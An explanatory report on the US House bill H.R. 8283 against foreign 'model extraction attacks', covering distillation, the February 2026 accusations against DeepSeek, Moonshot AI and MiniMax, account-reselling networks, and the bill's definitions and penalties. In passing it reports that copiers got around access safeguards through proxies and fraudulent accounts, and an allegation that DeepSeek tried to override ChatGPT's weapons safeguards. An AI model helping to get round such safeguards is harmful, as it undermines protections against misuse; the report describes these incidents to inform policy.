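# The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) in the House Foreign Affairs Committee and after

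## What is the bill, and what must happen before a committee vote becomes law?

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026 (H.R. 8283) is a US House bill that targets foreign companies that copy American AI models by asking them questions in bulk and training rival models on the answers. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it on April 15, 2026. The next day, Maggie Eastland reported in Bloomberg's *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* that the House Foreign Affairs Committee would take it up the following week, along with more than a dozen other export-control proposals. The committee approved it 43–0 with one amendment on April 22, according to its *4/22/2026 Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026).

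The bill would have the federal government identify foreign parties that copy closed American models without permission, publish their names, and hold a vote among officials on whether to put them on an export blacklist. It would also allow, but not require, the president to freeze their property.

That description fits both the bill as introduced and the bill as the committee amended it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to H.R. 8283* (2026) replaced the Secretary of State with the Secretary of Commerce, who would now run the investigation and keep the public list. Some descriptions still give the State Department a leading role, including *Huizenga legislation seeks to prevent theft of AI technology from US firms*, a report by the Michigan radio station WIRX from before the committee vote.

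The House Foreign Affairs Committee has the bill because the bill's penalties are export controls and sanctions, and the committee handles both. Half of the 22 measures on its April 22 agenda had the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 in their titles. Under that law, the Commerce Department decides what American technology may go abroad and to whom.

Huizenga chairs the committee's South and Central Asia Subcommittee, which also oversees export enforcement. He had raised the copying of AI models there two months earlier, accusing the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI of stealing from American labs "through a method called distillation" (*South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks*, 2026). In the same remarks, he promoted his Chip Security Act, an earlier bill against the smuggling of AI chips. Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, has chaired the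 full committee since the start of the current Congress (Legis1, 2026). Mast's April 22 announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026), led with a different bill, which would restrict China's access to chipmaking machines.

### Distillation, and how it differs from stealing a model

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Suppose a company wants a small model that can answer questions about tax. It writes 100,000 questions, sends them to a large, capable model (the "teacher") and saves the replies, so nobody has to write the answers by hand. It then trains its own model (the "student") on these pairs until its answers are close to the teacher's. The student gains a good deal of the teacher's skill at tax, but much less of its skill at anything the questions didn't cover.

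Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, explained the technique to senators on the day of the House committee's vote. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) said that Google researchers first developed it in 2015 for models that recognise images and speech. Developers of today's language models often use it to generate training data, because a model's capability depends heavily on the quality and quantity of its data.

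Distilling a model is different from stealing it outright. A trained model consists of a very long set of numbers, called weights, and the file that holds them probably runs to several terabytes for a leading model. A thief who gets that file has the whole model and can run or modify it without the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into it. Someone who distils a model does not get the file. They send the model requests as a customer would, usually through an application programming interface (API), the channel businesses use to reach a commercial model, and collect the text it returns. They still need a model of their own to train on that text, and the chips and engineers to do the training. Toner concluded that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of development but cannot be used to steal a whole model. Outsiders cannot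 easily judge how much it helps. An article in Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, adds that the gain probably varies with the capability the copier is after and with how well the copier can fit the new data into its own training.

According to Toner, querying a model does not give the user its weights, but the bill does not entirely separate copying a model through queries from taking its weights. The opening statement of principles in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) lists "model weights" and "model architectures" among the things that foreign parties acquire through "model extraction attacks", the bill's name for unauthorised copying. The committee's amendment did not change that passage.

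AI companies often use distillation, and it is not wrong in itself. Google makes its fast and cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling its larger Gemini models, and it needs no permission because it owns both. Academics routinely distil other companies' models for research, and Toner said that the field largely accepts this as long as they are not building a commercial competitor. Eastland similarly said that companies tolerate distillation for training smaller, less advanced systems, but that their terms of use forbid anyone to replicate a leading model without authorisation. The commercial reason is that a company that has paid to build a model does not want to sell a rival the means of undercutting it.

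So sending a model questions and training another on its answers can be ordinary engineering or a breach of contract, depending on who does it, for what purpose and under what terms. The bill calls training that keeps to the owner's terms "a legitimate research method" in its statement of principles, and excludes it from its definition of an attack. Early in 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic accused Chinese firms of violating their terms of service by distilling their models. Under the bill, such conduct could also bring penalties from the US government.

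### What the two penalties would stop

The first is the Entity List, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains. It names foreign companies and other parties. Nobody may send listed parties American goods, software or technology covered by export rules without a BIS licence. For a Chinese AI developer, the most serious loss would be lawful access to American chips and equipment that it could otherwise have bought. The restriction also applies to distributors in third countries who want to pass the goods on to a listed party. But a listing restricts only what is sent to the listed company, so it does not affect the company's bank accounts or forbid Americans to buy from it or use its products.

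A freeze under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) goes much further. The bill would let the president "block and prohibit all transactions" in an offender's property if that property is in the United States, enters it, or comes into the possession of an American person or company. Property includes any legal interest, such as a debt or a contract right. The owner keeps title to a frozen asset but cannot use, sell or move it. If the Chinese developer held dollars in a New York bank, an Entity List designation would leave the account open, but a freeze would require the bank to lock it. Anyone who violated the freeze would face IEEPA's civil and criminal penalties.

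Both measures bind Americans as well as the foreign company. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), an analysis that favours the bill, warns that a listing would burden American cloud providers and model platforms with checking whether their customers are listed companies or their affiliates. A freeze would also cover payments, hosting arrangements and licences, and would raise hard questions for American firms whose products run on Chinese "open-weight" models, which anyone can download.

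Neither penalty would be automatic. Placement on the Entity List would require a majority vote of the End-User Review Committee, a panel of several government agencies. The freeze would be optional, because the bill uses the word "may".

### From a committee to the president's desk

A House bill starts when a member submits it electronically or drops it into the "hopper", a wooden box on the House floor. The Speaker then refers it to the committees with jurisdiction over its subject, on the advice of the House's nonpartisan parliamentarian. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes these steps and most of those below. H.R. 8283 was introduced with one co-sponsor, John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China. The Speaker referred it only to the Foreign Affairs Committee.

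Committees receive far more bills than they can work on, and the chair chooses which ones to take up. The decisive step is the markup, a meeting where members propose and vote on amendments, then vote on whether to send the bill to the full House. The chair may hold a hearing before the markup but doesn't have to. Committees rarely mark up a bill they expect to reject. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved all 22 measures before it on April 22, so approval alone is weak evidence of a bill's prospects.

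The committee ordered the bill reported that day. A bill does not count as reported until the committee files it in the House, often with a written report that explains the provisions, records the votes and estimates the cost, and the filing can come some time after the order. Two sources describe the bill's status loosely. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation* lists the bill under "Legislation Passed Today by House Foreign Affairs", which readers could easily mistake for passage by the House. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes the bill as already "reported out" after the markup.

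The committee vote also left the bill's text unchanged, because a committee can only recommend amendments and the House decides whether to adopt them. Huizenga's amendment to switch from State to Commerce is therefore a recommendation until the House acts on it.

After the committee files its report, the bill goes on a calendar of measures eligible for debate. Many bills never get further, because the majority party's leaders decide what comes to the floor. They usually bring up a bill with broad support under a fast procedure called suspension of the rules, which allows 40 minutes of debate and no amendments from the floor. To pass this way, the bill needs two thirds of the members voting, or 290 votes if all 435 members take part. Most bills that reach the House floor are considered under this procedure, and one that came out of committee with no votes against it would be a natural candidate.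 If the bill falls short, the House can take it up again on terms set by its Rules Committee and pass it by a simple majority, as the Congressional Research Service's *Suspension of the Rules in the House* explains.

The Senate is slower because most measures there have no time limit on debate. A minority can therefore hold off a final vote, and ending debate usually takes 60 of the 100 senators. The Senate does much of its business by unanimous consent, which is quicker, but a single senator can block it by objecting. H.R. 8283 would have the executive branch send its findings to both House Foreign Affairs and the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs, which indicates that Banking is the counterpart committee.

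Both chambers must approve identical text. If the Senate changes a House bill, the two chambers trade versions or appoint a conference committee to negotiate a single version. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Congress seldom overrides a veto, which takes two thirds of those voting in each chamber.

### Travelling inside the defense bill

A bill can also become law as part of a larger one. Its sponsor can try to add the text to a bill that Congress is much more likely to pass. For a measure touching on security, the usual choice is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. Just Security's analysis raised this possibility soon after the April markup, and Huizenga tried it in June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would have added the Deterring American AI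 Model Theft Act to the end of the defense bill as a new division, with its own title and statement of principles.

An amendment of this kind must first reach the House floor. The Rules Committee, where the majority party holds nine of the thirteen seats, typically decides which amendments members may offer. If the House adopts the amendment and then passes the defense bill, the added text needs no separate Senate vote, but it must survive negotiations between the chambers. Negotiators can drop a provision that appears in only one chamber's version or add one that appears in neither. The fiscal 2027 NDAA, H.R. 8800, was partway through this process by October 15, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the version passed by the full House with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version.

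By either route, the bill must become law before the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Bills lapse at the end of the two-year Congress in which they were introduced, however far they have advanced. The sponsor could reintroduce the same text in the next Congress, but it would get a new number and go back to a committee, and the 43–0 vote would not carry over.

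## Why did Congress take up AI model copying in April 2026?

Members of Congress had heard accusations of model copying a year before Huizenga's bill. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled some of the best American models at a low reported cost. OpenAI and its partner Microsoft then began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data without authorisation, according to a Bloomberg story published in the Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had copied American models in breach of their owners' terms. The committee relied partly on OpenAI, which said that DeepSeek employees had got past its safeguards to collect its models' reasoning, and that R1's reasoning and phrasing resembled those of its own models.

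In February 2026, three American companies published new evidence within eleven days, and two of them gave figures.

### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reported

OpenAI sent the Select Committee a memo on February 12 that accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI said it had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees getting around its access restrictions, partly by sending requests through third parties that hid their source. It also said the employees had written code to collect outputs automatically, according to a Reuters story in The News, *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, noted a further allegation that DeepSeek may have tried to override ChatGPT's safeguards on chemical and biological weapons (*OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole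 its Intellectual Property*, 2026).

*China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026) quoted OpenAI as seeing behaviour similar to DeepSeek's from "several major Chinese LLM providers" and some university laboratories. OpenAI said that most of the activity seemed to come from China and some from Russia. When the Select Committee summed up the evidence in April, it gave figures from Anthropic and Google but none from OpenAI. A company in OpenAI's position can see who asked its models for text and what they received, but not what they did with the text afterwards.

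Google published its findings the same day in the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). The report described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that seemed intended to reproduce the Gemini model's reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google said its systems spotted the campaign in real time and protected the model's internal reasoning. It did not name a company or country as the source, but it attributed such attempts in general to private companies and researchers around the world. It said it had seen no direct attacks on leading models by the government-backed hacking groups it tracks.

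Some of the people who advised Congress overstated how far Google had blamed Chinese companies in its report. Toner told senators that all three companies had detected attacks by Chinese firms, and Mahmood listed Google among the companies that had accused Chinese competitors. The House Select Committee on China, however, noted that the activity Google saw was "not limited to China".

Anthropic made the most detailed accusation on February 23, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It said three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It said it had high confidence in all three attributions, which it based on IP addresses, technical data attached to requests and, in some cases, what other companies had seen on their own services.

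| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it wanted | How Anthropic traced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies on political topics | Request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of software tools, coding, computer vision | Request data that matched public profiles of senior staff |
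| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools | Request data and infrastructure, with timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

MiniMax accounted for about four fifths of the exchanges, and DeepSeek, the subject of the Select Committee's 2025 investigation, for about 1%. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

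The number of exchanges is a better guide to the amount of copying than the number of accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. Lawfare explained that those customers include professors, students, software developers and hobbyists who only want to use a model they cannot buy at home.

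Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders have to take its attributions largely on trust. It wrote that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but gave no measurement of this. It traced the campaigns to companies, not to the Chinese government, though it warned that foreign labs could later pass what they learned to military and intelligence agencies.

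### How the accused responded

DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about OpenAI's memo, The News reported. Neither Anthropic nor the Select Committee included a reply from the companies they accused.

The Chinese government's best-known response came too late to affect the committee vote. On April 23, the day after the markup, the White House made a similar accusation in a memo, and China called it slander, according to the headline of 4o4-ai's *US accuses China of industrial-scale AI theft*. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, also written after the memo, attributed the American campaign to unease about China's progress in AI, especially its open models. That may be right about American motives, but it doesn't settle whether the copying took place.

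Another objection came from the American publication CyberScoop. Its coverage of the 2025 investigation called OpenAI's complaint ironic, because OpenAI and other American developers face lawsuits accusing them of taking protected work to train their own models. The comparison is politically awkward for the companies but matters less to the bill, which is based on national security and foreign policy as well as property.

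### How much the copying helps

On April 16, the day after Huizenga introduced the bill, the Select Committee held a hearing on model copying, where two of the witnesses disagreed about how much distillation has helped Chinese companies. Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's AI agenda, wrote that Chinese AI development is "largely founded on" the distillation of leading American models. His main evidence was that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. He argued that copying would naturally produce such a steady lag, while independent invention would not. But he conceded that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI.

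Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told the same hearing that the campaigns were serious but "do not fully explain" China's progress. He said that distillation can improve a model only so far, and that Chinese companies have published technical work that American researchers recognise as new. He thought the Chinese companies had stayed close behind the Americans through some mixture of more efficient models, smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad and distillation. That mixture could also produce a steady lag, so Mahmood's argument from the gap is weak.

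Toner, who testified six days later, took a position closer to Chan's. She said the scale of the campaigns suggested at least some benefit, but that distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese developers keep up. An assessment in Just Security that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone" is compatible with her view and Chan's.

A later attempt to answer the question with numbers shows how little outsiders can establish. In June 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, published *Adversarial Distillation*. The paper cited an estimate by Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges with Claude contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, the small units of text that language models process. The research group Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion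 tokens in the stage of R1's training in which the model learned to imitate good answers. CNAS concluded that even a third of the Claude material would exceed that dataset "by orders of magnitude".

But the three companies took unequal shares. If their exchanges were of similar length, MiniMax collected roughly 20 to 50 times as much text as DeepSeek used in that stage of R1. DeepSeek collected between about 1.4 billion and 3.8 billion tokens from Claude, less than the R1 dataset. So the comparison is impressive for MiniMax but of little use for judging DeepSeek's copying of Claude.

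A real test would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the copied material and once without. CNAS noted that analysts have neither the model nor the data, and that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It still thought the evidence was strong enough to act on, because well-funded companies in a fiercely competitive market would be unlikely to go to such trouble without some benefit. This is a good reason to believe that distillation helps, but it doesn't show whether stopping it would set Chinese developers back by weeks or by a year.

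### From the February hearing to the bill

Huizenga chaired a hearing on export enforcement on February 24, the day after Anthropic's announcement. Reuters had also just reported that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from sale to China. In his opening remarks, published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Huizenga linked the two stories, saying that Beijing was stealing chips and models because China's own AI chips could not compete.

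He said that a Chinese model released that month had called itself Claude when asked to identify itself, and cited this as proof of how "brazen" the copying was. This is weaker evidence than Anthropic's account records, because chatbot conversations are all over the web and a model can pick up another model's name from them without anyone having distilled that other model.

The hearing was largely meant to press for stronger enforcement by BIS. Huizenga said the administration had asked for a 77% increase in the agency's budget, mostly for enforcement, which the House supported, but the Senate agreed to only 23%. He promoted his Chip Security Act but proposed nothing specific against distillation that day; his bill on that subject came seven weeks later.

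By then Huizenga had another reason, an Anthropic model called Mythos with unusually strong cyber capabilities. In a statement that Eastland quoted, he called model extraction attacks "the latest frontier of Chinese economic coercion and theft of US intellectual property" and said it was critical to stop China from stealing advances like Mythos. This was a concern about future attacks, as Anthropic's February report did not mention Mythos and the campaigns it described targeted more ordinary skills, such as coding. A rival that copied a model like Mythos might gain a means of breaking into computer systems as well as a commercial product.

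In an interview with WIRX, Huizenga linked the bill to older complaints about China. He said China got around patents and legal limits on what companies can ship there by stealing technology.

Eastland reported in mid-April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had recently started sharing information to detect unauthorised distillation. They did so through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to Fudan University. Sharing helps because a copier can spread its requests over several companies' services, so that each company sees only part of the campaign. CNAS found that privacy commitments and legal constraints still limited what the companies could share, particularly when customers reached a model through a cloud provider such as Amazon rather than its developer.

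### The Select Committee's report

The House Select Committee on China released its own investigation, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, on April 16. Most of it concerns chips and chipmaking equipment. One of its eight findings deals with distillation and adds a description of the resale market to the companies' accusations.

The committee identified two free software tools that relay requests to American models, which people had copied and modified about 11,000 times, and three businesses that resell access:

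- CloseAI lists Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Tsinghua University and Peking University among its customers, and advertises "model distillation training" as a main use of its service. Its prices include an allowance for accounts that American companies shut down.
- BianXie AI claims more than 20,000 customers and appears to use accounts connected with American universities.
- Chatfire supplies more than 70 smaller resellers and handles over $1 million of model use a day.

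These details come largely from the resellers' own websites, where they have an incentive to exaggerate. The details also do not connect the resellers to the campaigns Anthropic described. The committee did not name DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or MiniMax among CloseAI's customers. The Select Committee acknowledged in a note that it had not confirmed whether the American companies knew of each service or had traced abuse to it. The finding is good evidence that access to American models is easy to buy in China, but weaker evidence about who uses it to train competing models.

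The committee went further and called the conduct "systematic, state-adjacent, and strategically directed". It based this partly on the resellers' use of networks run by China Telecom and China Unicom, because Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the state. This requirement could give the authorities access to the traffic, but it doesn't show that they organised the copying. The committee also qualified its use of the word "steal", saying that some of the conduct in that part of the report was plainly unlawful while some exploited gaps that existing law "does not always reach cleanly".

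The committee's recommendations on distillation were tougher in some respects than Huizenga's bill. It wanted Congress to name DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax and tell BIS to evaluate them for the Entity List, with a presumption that BIS would refuse any licence to supply them. BIS had used the same legal authority to list another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, in January 2025. The committee also wanted the State Department to assess the threat and refer suitable cases to the Justice Department for possible prosecution under laws including the Economic Espionage Act. It proposed to define unauthorised distillation as a category of controlled technology transfer. The definition would cover anyone who bypassed access controls, used fraudulent credentials or broke terms that forbid using a model's outputs to build a competitor.

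Huizenga's bill used the Entity List, but through a general procedure for identifying offenders. Eastland observed that the bill might therefore achieve the committee's aim for the three companies indirectly. Both documents also encouraged a government-supported centre where companies could share information about attacks. The bill added a public list of offenders and an optional freeze on their property, neither of which the committee had recommended.

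The two efforts were close in time, and Moolenaar had a part in both, but the House Select Committee on China did not endorse H.R. 8283 in its report. *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026), the committee's announcement of the report, highlighted only bills about chips, chipmaking equipment and cloud computing. Distillation came before the Foreign Affairs Committee as a small part of a larger campaign over export controls.

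### Three complaints about the same conduct

The companies and their supporters in Congress made three complaints about distillation, and the evidence for them differs.

One reason is that American companies lose money. They have spent heavily on data centres and staff, and Eastland reported that nearly free Chinese models undercut the revenue they need to recover that spending. Nobody has published an estimate of the sales lost specifically to distillation, and one would be difficult to make. Chan said that developers choose Chinese models because they are cheap, capable and free to download and adapt. His leading example was Alibaba's Qwen, which Airbnb uses for customer service, and Anthropic did not name Alibaba among the companies it accused in February. American companies would still lose customers to Chinese competitors if all distillation stopped, though perhaps fewer.

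Another complaint is that distillation weakens chip controls. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to limit the computing power Chinese developers have for training models. A developer that collects a stronger model's answers gets training material made on American chips, and can save its own chips for other work. Anthropic argued that this makes chip controls look less effective than they are, because observers mistake copied abilities for Chinese ingenuity. It added that large-scale copying requires advanced chips, so the controls also limit distillation. The bill's penalty fits this argument, since the Entity List cuts off supplies. The importance of the argument depends on how much distillation contributes to Chinese models' abilities, which is unsettled.

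The last complaint is about safety. American companies train their models to refuse, for example, to help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic warned that a model built through illicit distillation is unlikely to keep those protections, and that the danger grows if its developer releases it for anyone to download. OpenAI had told the Select Committee that DeepSeek's model lacked safety guardrails. This is plausible because someone who collects a model's answers about coding gets examples of good code and few examples of refusals. But the copier could add safeguards, and a Chinese developer that never distilled anything could release an equally capable model without them. Google Threat Intelligence Group, by contrast, described distillation mainly as theft of intellectual property, and said the risk falls on the companies that develop and sell models and typically not on ordinary users.

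## What would the bill do, and to whom?

The April 15, 2026, House text of H.R. 8283 has five sections. Section 1 gives the title, section 2 is a nonbinding statement of principles, section 3 defines the terms, section 4 orders an investigation and section 5 sets out the penalties. The committee's amendment moved the State Department's duties to Commerce but did not change what counts as an attack, who can be penalised, the deadlines or the penalties.

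### What counts as an attack

A "model extraction attack" has two parts, a purpose and a manner. The purpose is to use a closed model's capabilities, without authorisation, "to replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The manner is any one of these:

- The querying gets round the owner's access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions.
- The person uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials.
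- The querying breaks terms of use that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to replicate, develop, train or improve another model.

Any one of the three conditions is enough, because the bill joins them with "or". If Anthropic described the campaigns against Claude correctly, they would meet all three, because the companies used fraudulent accounts to reach a service that Anthropic does not sell in China, and broke its terms. But a developer in Toronto could also commit an attack without deceiving anyone, if she opened an account in her own name, paid her bills and trained a small model on the replies in breach of the owner's terms. The bill sets no minimum number of queries, and the new model does not have to compete with the old one unless the owner's terms make that a condition. Each company's terms therefore determine what counts as a breach, and the company can change them.

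Getting around an access restriction would not count as an attack under the bill unless the purpose was to build a model. A student in Shanghai who disguises his location to get Claude's help with an essay evades a geographic restriction, but he isn't building a model.

The definition starts with "extracting" a model's capabilities and then applies its tests to "such querying", although it has not mentioned querying before. It most likely covers only copying done by querying a model. On that reading, it would not cover someone who broke into a company's servers and took the model's weights, even though the statement of principles mentions weights. American computer-crime law already covers such break-ins.

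Purpose would usually be hard to prove, because owners cannot see what happens to the answers. The bill allows officials to infer it from "the totality of circumstances", but does not require them to. Its examples are the volume, pattern and timing of the queries, their concentration on particular capabilities, the coordinated use of several accounts, and a match between the querying and the development of another model. Anthropic relied on similar evidence when it said that traffic from MiniMax fitted the company's public product plans. Officials would need some care, because a firm that tests chatbots might also send thousands of similar questions from several accounts.

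The definition excludes training that keeps to the owner's terms, has the owner's express authorisation, or falls within a "permitted exception", which the bill does not explain. For instance, Anthropic could give a university written permission to train a research model on Claude's answers. The bill itself makes no exception for academic research or security testing, so a foreign researcher depends on what the owner allows.

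Only closed models with American owners get this protection. For a model to count as closed, its owner must keep its weights or other key technical information private, set the terms of use, and allow access only through an API or another interface that the owner controls. A model still qualifies if a cloud company hosts it with the owner's permission. Under the bill, it would not be an attack to copy an American model that anyone can download or a closed model owned by a French company.

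### Who the bill covers

The bill would penalize only foreigners. It would not apply to an American start-up that trained a rival to Claude on Claude's answers, though Anthropic might take legal action against the company.

A foreign person or entity becomes an "entity of concern" by meeting any one of three tests:

- Location: it is in a country of concern, or it or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters there.
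- Control: it operates under the direction or control of an entity that meets the location test.
- Conduct: it "is conducting or attempting to conduct" a model extraction attack on an American-owned closed model.

The countries of concern are China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and Russia. The government could add others, but only from the Commerce Department's Country Group D:5 list as it stood on January 1, 2026. The list covers countries under a US arms embargo, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An addition would require a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and a designation based on the bill's investigation.

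The location test covers a very large number of people and businesses that have done nothing wrong. A bakery in Chengdu, for example, is an entity of concern, but this has no consequences for the bakery because the penalties apply only to parties that officials identify as attackers or as suppliers of accounts.

The conduct test in the bill's operative text has no geographic limit. A start-up in Paris with no links to China or Russia would become an entity of concern by copying an American model, and officials could then name it publicly and penalise it. The bill's official description refers to "foreign adversaries", and Huizenga has presented the bill as a measure against China, so an administration may never use it against a company in an allied country.

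Location still matters for past offences because the conduct test is written in the present tense. If the Paris start-up and a Beijing company both copied a model in 2025 and then stopped, the Beijing company would still be an entity of concern because of its location, but the Paris company arguably would not. The investigation covers only entities of concern, so it would arguably exclude the Paris company.

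| Hypothetical party | Entity of concern? | Exposed to the bill's penalties? |
|---|---|---|
| A Beijing lab that trains a model on answers it got through false accounts | Yes, by location | Yes |
| A contractor in Dubai who sends the questions on the lab's orders | Yes, by control and conduct | Yes |
| A Paris start-up that uses its own account and breaks the terms | Yes, by conduct | Yes, at least while the copying continues |
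| A Seattle start-up that does the same | No, because it is American | No |
| A student in Shanghai who uses a resold account for coursework | Yes, by location | No, because he is not building a model |

The bill uses the term "United States person" to separate Americans from foreigners but does not define it. Other American laws define it differently from one another, and the choice of definition could affect how the bill treats the Chinese subsidiary of an American company.

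### The people who sell the accounts

The bill would not cover the student in Shanghai, but it might cover whoever sold him the account. It defines a "fraudulent account network provider" as any foreign entity that "knowingly and intentionally" supplies entities of concern with accounts that let them use closed models, when the owner's terms bar them from those models because of their location. Supplying includes creating, obtaining, maintaining, selling and brokering accounts.

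A seller can meet the definition without knowing that anyone is training a model. The reseller CloseAI appears to clearly meet it, if the House Select Committee on China described its business correctly. A reseller whose customers were all hobbyists and professors would also meet it.

The bill includes an exception for free expression. An entity that "creates or transmits location information" so that people in countries of concern can reach the internet to express themselves freely is not a provider "on the basis of this activity alone". The exception seems intended for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country. A VPN company that only disguises its customers' location would not count as a provider, but if it also sold them Claude accounts, the exception would not cover the sales.

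The bill would only partly cover resellers in third countries. Its definition of a provider includes any foreign entity, but the initial assessment covers only providers that are also entities of concern. An independent reseller in Hanoi is neither in a country of concern nor controlled by anyone in one, and selling accounts is not the same as conducting an attack. Later assessments would cover any provider that had facilitated attacks. The reseller could therefore eventually face an Entity List vote, but apparently not a freeze, which applies only to entities of concern.

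This is probably an oversight. Just Security noted that proxy accounts have been central to the copying campaigns and that some of the networks behind them are outside China.

### The investigation and the public list

The Secretary of State, or the Secretary of Commerce in the amended version, would have 180 days from enactment to complete an assessment. The work would involve every agency on the Operating Committee for Export Policy, an interagency panel on export controls. Its main task is to determine which entities of concern have conducted attacks, at any time in the past, and which are account providers. The assessment must also:

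- identify the countries where attacks originate and any agencies of the governments of countries of concern that have materially helped the attackers
- analyse the attackers' methods, including, as far as possible, where account providers have their offices and data centres
- estimate the number of attempted attacks in the previous two calendar years, and the economic and security consequences of the successful ones
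- compare ways of detecting attacks
- describe what the government is doing to help the companies, and set out a plan for working with allies.

Officials must consult the companies whose models have been targeted, as well as other firms, academics and industry bodies. The targeted companies can decline to take part.

Just Security values this work because the public debate has so far relied on disclosures from the companies that complained. It also expects findings on how much distillation contributes to each Chinese developer's models, which the witnesses disagreed about in April. The bill doesn't quite require those findings. It calls for an assessment of the economic and security "consequences" of attacks, which officials could provide by estimating American losses while leaving Chinese gains vague.

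By day 210, the Commerce Department must report the findings to the two congressional committees that oversee export controls. The report must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex, and Commerce must update it every year for three years with any new offenders. By the same day, Commerce must publish guidance on how to detect, prevent and respond to attacks, without disclosing a company's confidential information unless it has permission. After the initial assessment, Commerce would keep looking for new attacks "routinely", with no end date.

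The bill also directs Commerce to set up a channel through which model owners can report attacks voluntarily and in confidence. Neither version of the text requires the government to share information in return through this channel, although the published guidance would give companies some of what officials learn. Just Security presumes that the government would share information, and the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate of the amended bill, *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), treats this as a requirement. The bill also does nothing to help companies share information with each other. According to Just Security, they hold back partly because they fear breaking antitrust law, and Congress could use the bill to give them legal protection.

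The AI Model Extraction Attackers List, the most public part of the scheme, would appear on a government website "for up to 5 years". It would name individuals and entities of concern that the assessments identify as having "conducted or directed" attacks "in the past year". Account providers would be listed only if they had conducted or directed attacks themselves. The five-year limit could mean that the website closes after five years or that each name can stay up for that long. The bill sets neither a start date for that period nor a deadline for publishing the list. Being listed would have no legal effect of its own, but a bank or chip supplier might well avoid a listed company.

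The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would cost $35 million from 2026 to 2031 and add work equivalent to five full-time employees.

### A vote on the Entity List

Section 5 would require the End-User Review Committee to vote on whether to add offenders to the Entity List, but the committee could vote no.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* sets out the committee's existing rules. The Department of Commerce chairs the committee, and the other members are the departments of State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Adding a company to the list requires a majority, which means three votes when four departments take part. The committee normally votes within 30 days of receiving a proposal. A department that disagrees with the result can appeal to two higher interagency bodies and finally to the president.

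Each entry on the list specifies which goods and technology need a licence and how strictly officials will review applications. The bill leaves these choices to the committee and does not include the presumption of refusal that the House Select Committee on China recommended, so a company could be listed on fairly lenient terms.

The vote must also cover an offender's affiliates, which the bill identifies by ownership of "50 percent or more in the aggregate, directly or indirectly". If a Chinese lab owned 30% of a cloud company directly and 20% through a wholly owned subsidiary, the cloud company would count. According to Just Security, the purpose is to stop an offender from buying chips through a nominally separate company. The bill does not make clear whether affiliates include a parent that owns most of an offender, or only companies that the offender owns.

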